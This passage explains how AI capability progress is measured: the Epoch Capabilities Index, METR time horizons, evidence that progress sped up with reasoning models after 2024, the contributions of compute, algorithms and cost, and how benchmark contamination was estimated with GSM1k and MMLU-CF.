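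On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula, which describes each model with a single number, accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. A model's capability number is therefore an average over its strengths and weaknesses, and it depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. For example, splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight.

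The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests, because a very difficult test and an extremely difficult one look much the same when every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests, though later scores should correct this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same formula but rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units a year corresponds very roughly to 13 ECI points a year.

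An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with others, because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI could have set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, so GPT-5's actual value doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. To interpret a difference in ECI, a reader can convert it into expected scores on particular tests. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the school-science test called ARC. The two tests have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

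Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjusting them to a common range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition and every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

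The intervals are much wider for early models. The following estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which also reports that the index rose faster after April 2024.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
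| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

Gopher's interval is 27 points wide, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. The data go back only to December 2021, so the index does not cover GPT-2 or the original GPT-3. Estimates for later models have become more precise. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, about half as wide as before.

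### Converting scores into working time

Working time is a more familiar unit than ECI points. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, applies this unit to nine existing benchmarks. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours. The models dated back to 2019, so unlike the ECI, this series covers the whole period from GPT-2 to GPT-5. On average, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI calculates that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Few ordinary benchmarks could measure both gains, because GPT-3 scored near the bottom of the hard ones and GPT-5 scored near the top of the easy ones.

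To apply the idea to tests such as GPQA, METR used existing scores and a formula very similar to the one for joining benchmarks. With the chance level c included, it can be written as

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time a person needs for the question, and β sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. On a four-option test, it would get about 73% of 30-minute questions right, 62.5% of one-hour questions and 52% of two-hour questions. The score at the horizon is above 50% because guessing adds some correct answers.

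The human times are the first weak point. For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged the times recorded by two experts for each question. It had less data for other tests. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated times for the competition problems in MATH by attempting 28 himself and solving 24. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his typical times when preparing for job interviews.

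On some tests, METR also lengthened the times to allow for people who fail. If only one person in ten can solve a 20-minute problem, ten people will need to try it on average, so the problem counts as roughly 200 minutes. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing difficulty, but a long horizon on a mathematics test therefore doesn't necessarily mean hours of continuous work.

METR also needed a value for β, which it could estimate directly when it had results for individual questions or separate scores for easy and hard ones. When it had only an overall score, it assumed the average from its software tasks, about 0.6, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If all the questions took people equally long, a tenfold increase in the odds of a correct answer would mean 3.8 doublings of the horizon with β at 0.6, but 7.7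 with β at 0.3.

By this method, horizons on science questions, competition mathematics and programming ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Those for Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR considers each estimate noisy and puts more weight on the general pattern, which suggests that METR's software tasks were not unusual among intellectual tests, though progress was slower in at least one practical field.

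GPQA Diamond also shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 Turbo, an early 2024 model, did noticeably worse on questions that took experts longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from 2025, did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. When success barely falls with length, estimating the length at which it reaches 50% requires extending a nearly flat line far beyond the longest question. METR therefore left out results where β, which measures how steeply success falls with length, was below 0.25. It suggested that wrong official answers might cause the pattern, since a strong model would lose marks on those questions whatever their length.

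The two long scales agree fairly well with each other. Ho and colleagues related their capability numbers to METR's horizons for software tasks using 60% of the models that had both, and found that the relationship predicted the rest well:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 units a year then means the horizon doubles about every four months. The conversion is rougher for individual models. It implies that the horizon grew 48-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about twice the 25-fold growth measured on METR's own tasks.

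### Does capability have a natural unit?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show how much better one model is than another. For everyday purposes, a degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but an exam mark isn't a fixed amount of ability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better, because the size of the gap depends on which questions the teacher chose.

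Time horizons have a real unit, minutes, but it may not be a unit of capability. GPT-4's horizon is 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's is 25 times GPT-4's, so the earlier step is slightly larger as a ratio. If GPT-3's horizon counts as 1, GPT-4's is 36 and GPT-5's is 900. The differences are then 35 and 864, so the later step is about 25 times larger. The data don't determine whether ratios or differences are the right way to measure progress.

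Lewis applies the same reasoning to two later Claude models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests instead that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. Steady progress in difficulty would then look exponential when measured in human working time.

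The ECI has no such runaway growth, but its units depend on which curve is fitted to the scores. With the usual S-curve, going from 27% to 50% on a test always counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would give somewhat different gaps between models. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture stays similar even when every ECI value is replaced with the model's rank.

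Lewis is more worried about how researchers choose tests. They design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If the newer benchmarks have steeper slopes, scores will rise faster even when the rate of improvement hasn't changed. The slope term in the formula can correct for this, but only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve with the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the scores still rank the models but no longer determine how far apart they are.

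Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that a 10-point rise in its index, the ECI, should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with it. No independent measure of capability exists to check that claim. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. The ECI is still useful for combining incomplete results, but whether its trend is straight or curved depends partly on the formula.

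The objection does not affect the order of the models. In a discussion of *General capability*, Lewis agrees that a model that does better on some tests tends to do better on most others. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on any sensible scale, whatever the size of the gap. Stretching a scale also leaves dates unchanged. If a later model overtakes GPT-4 after 11 months, the interval is the same whether capability is measured in points, odds or minutes, although uncertainty in the scores can still make the date uncertain.

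Gains on a named test also remain meaningful, as long as nobody treats them as gains in general capability. GPT-4 scored 1% on the mock AIME and GPT-5 scored 91%, and the odds on MMLU grew about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models. These comparisons are harder to condense into a graph, but their meaning doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit.

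Claims about changes in speed are more vulnerable because they depend on the scale. Progress can double in speed when measured in ECI points but not when measured in minutes of METR's time horizon, so anyone claiming a change has to name the scale. Agreement between several scales makes the claim more convincing, though less so if the scales share assumptions. The ECI and METR's time horizons both rely on the logistic curve and combine easier and harder tests that may differ in slope.

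## Did progress speed up after 2024, and what drove it?

On most broad measures, the best models improved faster from 2024 onwards than before. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In the spring of 2024, however, it was reasonable to think progress was slowing.

### The 2024 case for a slowdown

In April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted the MMLU scores of OpenAI's models in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but the newly released GPT-4 Turbo scored barely higher than GPT-4.

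Marcus was responding to a popular claim that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. He pointed out that the study behind it had instead measured how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance was halving. A model that needs less computing power to train is not necessarily more capable.

MMLU was a poor test of whether progress had slowed. Marcus acknowledged that scores can't pass 100% and that the practical ceiling might be 95%, but he suspected that models hadn't reached it yet. He also compared steps of very different lengths. Scores rose about 15 points a year over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that pace, they would have risen another 16 points in the next 13 months, but GPT-4 was only 13.6 points below 100%.

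His second test, the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, did not have this problem. Marcus estimated that bright people could score 90% or more, and no model came close. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did only modestly better than GPT-4. He also noted that five to seven models were by then about as good as GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead.

Later measurements support his description of those thirteen months. The table lists values from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, alongside METR's time horizons.

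| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 6.6 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 91 minutes |

The ECI rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months before Marcus wrote and by more than 19 in the following year. He was right that progress had been slow, but wrong to suspect that models were approaching a wall, at least in the abilities these tests measure. GPT-4 had been so far ahead of its rivals that other developers spent much of that earlier period catching up. Marcus also listed hallucinations as an unsolved problem, and they were still a serious problem for frontier models in late 2025.

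Models without reasoning training were still improving in early 2025, but reasoning models had overtaken them. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February without reasoning training, at 137.6 on the ECI. That is almost 9 points above the original GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model released nine months earlier, but 5 points below o1, a reasoning model that was already ten weeks old. Scoring below o1 was disappointing for a new flagship, and it can also look like evidence of a slowdown if GPT-4.5 isn't compared with earlier non-reasoning models.

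### Two ways to compare the pace

Epoch AI's first analysis estimated that the record ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It used the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet at some date, tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

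The exact size and date of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on resampled data, the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, with 90% confidence. The change could have happened anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two trend lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, but the advantage was moderate, with only 17 data points. In a similar fit to METR's time horizons, the pace increased by 40% in October 2024.

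Ho and colleagues found nearly the same pattern on their original capability scale, with a 1.95-fold increase from April 2024. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag a possible acceleration for further investigation, not as proof of one.

Epoch AI's later comparison, with data from September 2026, gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. These figures measure something different from the earlier 15 and 8, so they are not an update of them.

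| | Earlier comparison | Later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | The best of any kind, before and after a date | The best non-reasoning models and the best reasoning models |
| Period for the slower pace | December 2021 to April 2024 | March 2023 to February 2025 |
| Period for the faster pace | April 2024 to December 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| ECI points a year | 8, then 15 | 6 and 14 |
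| Can the level jump? | No, the lines must meet | Yes, the lines are separate |

The periods in the later comparison overlap. In early 2025, o1 already held the overall record, but the line for non-reasoning models excludes o1 and continues to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points therefore covers only non-reasoning models, not the whole frontier before reasoning models. It is also lower partly because the line starts with GPT-4, which was exceptionally strong for its date.

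Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models also shows a jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning one, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the slower pace. The earlier comparison used two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't show a jump, and the steeper line had to start early to reach the later scores. This may be why that comparison found a change of pace five months before the first reasoning model.

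Reasoning may not explain all of the speed-up. The best score among non-reasoning models rose 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, compared with 1.4 in the previous thirteen months. A single trend line of 6 points a year hides this difference. GPT-4's score has a wide enough margin of error that part of the apparent speed-up could be noise.

### Testing the curves on later results

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough study, published in April. It uses four measures of progress:

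- the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line
- a mathematics index that combines MATH, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and recent competition problems
- an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2

For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves, ordered here from the slowest growth to the fastest:

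| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | One jump and one change of pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Keeps rising, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
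| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves on results they had held back:

1. They fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data.
2. They used it to predict all the later results.
3. They added the next data point, fitted the curve again and repeated the process until the data ran out.

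The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance. The analysis used four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best performance available on each day, so that a period with many releases would not count for more. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

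Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. Several curves with a steadily rising pace did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not establish an exact growth rate. They also knew when reasoning models had arrived before they chose which curves to test, so the test was not completely blind.

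WeirdML V2 was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such tight limits. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace.

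### Did language and science speed up too?

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and software can check whether a program runs or a numerical answer is right. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

GPQA is a useful test of whether progress sped up because it asks science questions that each have a single correct option. From GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing, grew 2.0-fold a year using Epoch AI's score for Claude and 2.8-fold a year using Anthropic's. From the full release of o1 to GPT-5.2 a year later, they grew 3.6-fold. That rate falls to 2.8-fold a year if counted from September 2024, when OpenAI first published o1's score.

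Reasoning models brought a sudden gain on GPQA, where o1 scored at least 12 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a few months earlier. There are too few scores here to tell whether progress was also faster afterwards.

There is less reason to expect such a jump in factual recall, because thinking for longer can't supply a fact that a model never learned. For coherent writing, scores on the best-known tests were already near the maximum before 2024, so those tests can't show whether progress sped up.

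### More computing power and more data

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Larger models and more training text both increase training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-2's training text contained about 11 billion tokens, although the model was probably trained on it many times over.

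Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its earlier report, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found growth of four- to fivefold a year. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP mostly did no better than guessing, but above that level Epoch AI found that scores rose about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

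With compute growing fivefold a year, that relationship would add about 8 points a year. The GPQA score rose by about 22 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, so more compute probably explains less than half of the gain. The 8-point estimate may be too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's main models also suggest that the source of progress changed:

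| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | – |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 160-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68-fold |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3-fold |

The last two estimates are rough, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models. Still, METR's time horizon grew by broadly similar factors from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although compute increased much less in the second step. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. But GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI.

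The effect of data is hard to separate from that of compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2-72B on 7 trillion tokens and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, which was about the same size, on 18 trillion. The newer model's ECI was 4 points higher, but the extra data also required about 2.6 times as much compute, and Alibaba may have improved its methods between the two models.

### Better algorithms and instruction tuning

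More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* gives DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 as examples of newer models that outperform older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

To measure this effect, Ho and colleagues first estimated how much capability increases with compute alone. They did this by comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama models, which share training methods. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of frontier models. By their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year.

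Algorithms alone would then have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, more than half the total gain of 0.55. But the estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate the effect of compute. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction each year in the compute needed for the same capability.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates and finds that all three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of running models, while one of the other estimates, from Epoch AI, concerns the compute needed to train them.

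*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute. That model may be far behind the frontier, so the estimate describes how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, which may differ from how quickly the best models improve.

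In instruction tuning, developers train a base model on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's judgements of its answers. This can raise a benchmark score without adding knowledge, because a model that understands the instructions is less likely to lose marks for answering in the wrong format.

Instruction tuning helped make models useful for answering questions, but it probably did not cause the later acceleration. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in January 2022, more than two years before progress sped up.

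### Learning from checkable answers and thinking for longer

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, software sets the reward by checking the model's final answer to each problem. People don't have to write worked solutions, but they need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Checking is easy for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer and hard for an essay.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 shows the combined effect of this training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much compute in its initial training to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME. Because this order-of-magnitude estimate covers three tests, it can't be converted into an exact number of GPQA points.

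The comparison doesn't show how much extra compute OpenAI used to train o1, because Epoch AI has no estimate for that model. Epoch AI does have estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released less than a month apart. These estimates assume that both models had the same initial training. R1's additional training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of V3's total. Yet R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, about a year's progress for non-reasoning models.

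R1 also uses more computation for each answer because it writes out a long chain of thought. The effect of this extra computation is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use the extra text well. Generating more answers helps much less. For example, voting among answers raised o1's GPQA score by only 0.7 points.

Gundlach and colleagues used cost to estimate how much progress came with more computation per answer. They took the models with the best GPQA Diamond score for their price and measured how quickly the odds of a correct answer rose. The odds grew about 3.7-fold a year without accounting for cost and about 2-fold a year at a constant cost, which is roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

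This supports the idea that thinking for longer contributed a lot to progress on GPQA, but cost is an imperfect measure of thinking time because larger models also cost more per token. Accounting for cost made almost no difference for the seven models that set overall GPQA records, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of rising cost from that of the passage of time.

Cost explained much less of the progress in mathematics and software repair than it did on GPQA. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models in these two fields without directly making each answer more expensive. If so, better training may have contributed more to progress in these fields, while longer answers may have contributed more on GPQA.

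### A lasting change or a single gain?

ECI scores jumped when models learned to reason, and so far progress has not returned to its old pace. A return to that pace would be expected if learning to reason had given models only one large gain.

The faster pace had not slowed after two years. The record rose by 12.4 points in the year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro, then by about 11 points in the nine months to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or 15 a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives Astra's score as 166. A line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models released up to June predicted 165.3 for Astra's launch date.

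The same data do not show that progress was still accelerating. The rise from 12.4 to 15 points a year is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and a constant pace of 14 points a year fits both periods. The exponential and hyperbolic curves from the April study remain possible, but they are not needed to explain the data.

Progress could be steady for two years and still depend on something that will run out. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports on an Epoch AI analysis of this possibility. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could expand it very quickly without spending much more overall.

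Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for initial training and 10 for reinforcement learning, the ratio Epoch AI estimates for o3. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, to 100 units, raises the total only from 110 to 200. Increasing it tenfold again, to 1,000 units, raises the total to 1,100, more than five times as much. xAI's launch slides for Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the model had already used equal amounts for both, although Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning's share was probably smaller.

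Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget. Progress might then slow unless developers find more efficient methods or spend much more. The results up to September 2026 show no slowdown, but one could still come later.

The pace also differs between fields. Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index in September 2026 but scored 3 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index. A steady rise in the overall ECI can therefore hide faster progress in one field and slower progress in another.

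### Cheaper scores, more expensive records

The cost of reaching a given score fell quickly, but setting a new record became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token they could find. They then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time among the best-value models.

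| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

At the GPQA rate, a score that costs $100 to achieve would cost about $19 a year later. The software result is much less certain, because it is based on only 13 data points and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that prices rose. Prices also fell faster for higher GPQA scores, by 31-fold a year in the highest band compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

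Earlier research had found that the price per token fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the tokens each model used. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves.

Companies also cut prices to compete, so better technology explains only part of the fall. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked at open models, which any company can host and which therefore tend to sell for little more than they cost to run. For the best-value open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explained about 1.4-fold of that, leaving the threefold improvement they attribute to algorithms. The improvement disappeared when they included all open models, so the threefold figure depends on counting only the best-value ones.

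The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. Newer record-holders were often larger or generated much longer chains of thought, which more than offset the fall in price per token.

For a user with a fixed budget, scores therefore improved at a different pace from the overall records. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores available below a given price had levelled off by late 2025, while the overall record kept rising. A tight budget mattered much less on the mock AIME, where a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score a $1 model had reached about three months earlier.

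## How much of the gain comes from leaked, faulty or guessable questions?

A benchmark score can rise without improvement in the ability people use it to measure. The model may have seen the questions during training or found clues in the answer options, or its developer may have published only the best results. Wrong official answers, however, can make scores too low.

Researchers have estimated several of these effects. They are large enough to change the ranking of two similar models, but too small to explain most of the roughly 50 points that the best models gained on both MMLU and GPQA.

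### How tests leak

Contamination takes several forms. In exact leakage, the training data contains a test question word for word, often with its answer. This can easily happen by accident, because most benchmarks are public and developers collect much of their training text from the web. In paraphrased leakage, the training data contains the same problem in different words. A developer may also train a model on many questions that resemble the test questions but don't duplicate them. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary training, because practice on similar questions can improve a model's ability in the subject as well as its test score.

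A model that has memorised a test can sometimes complete questions it sees only in part. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, gave models MMLU questions without the answer options, and some models wrote out the original options exactly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a similar result for the software-repair test SWE-bench. Models that saw only a bug's description identified the faulty file far more often in projects used in the test than in other projects.

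These results are good evidence of memorisation, but they don't show how many points it adds to a model's score. To estimate that, researchers write new questions of the same kind and compare models' scores on the old and new questions.

### New problems for an old arithmetic test

GSM8K's school word problems have been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote these without help from language models, and the researchers did not publish them before the comparison.

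The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

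| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral-7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

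With sets of this size, a change of up to about 3 points could be luck. The first three models' scores fell by more than that, while the frontier models' scores show no clear drop.

Frontier developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

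Memorisation also seems to explain only part of the drops. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which is usually higher if the model has seen the text before. That probability had a correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd, for example, did much worse on the new problems although it did not assign an especially high probability to the old ones. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and this may have given it information about GSM8K's solutions.

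Even the models whose scores fell sharply on the new problems had learned some arithmetic. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on these problems but still solved half of them.

### New questions for MMLU

Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft Research built MMLU-CF (short for "contamination-free") to replace MMLU. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains and kept 20,000 after several rounds of filtering. They published half and kept the other half private. Models scored almost the same on both halves, so a later gap will be a sign that the public half has leaked.

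GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but only 73.4% on the private half of MMLU-CF. Not all of that 14.6-point difference comes from leakage, because the researchers had deliberately chosen harder questions. They had also reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They measured the effect of each change:

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
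|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| MMLU-CF before any changes | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| All three changes | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

Rewording a question and shuffling its options shouldn't make it harder for someone who understands it. Together, these changes lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, a rough measure of how much the score depended on memorized originals from the web. When Zhao and colleagues applied all three changes to MMLU, GPT-4o's score fell more than it did on the new questions, which they take as a sign that more of MMLU had leaked.

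The 8.2-point gap between MMLU and the unchanged new questions reflects both the greater difficulty of the new questions and any leakage of the old ones, and this experiment can't separate the two. If the new questions are at least as hard as MMLU's, leakage accounts for no more than about 8 points of GPT-4o's MMLU score.

GPT-4o scored 16.6 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and 15.2 points higher on the private half of MMLU-CF, whose questions neither model had seen in that form. If leakage had produced most of GPT-4o's lead, the lead should have shrunk much more on the private questions.

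The gap between some similar models did change. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B scored nearly the same on MMLU (82.0% and 82.3%), but 68.9% and 63.7% on the new test. More leakage in Qwen2's training data could explain this, but so could the different mix of subjects.

### Reworded questions that filters miss

Developers often look for leaked questions by searching their training data for strings of words that also appear in a test. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for matching sequences of 13 words. This kind of search misses reworded questions.

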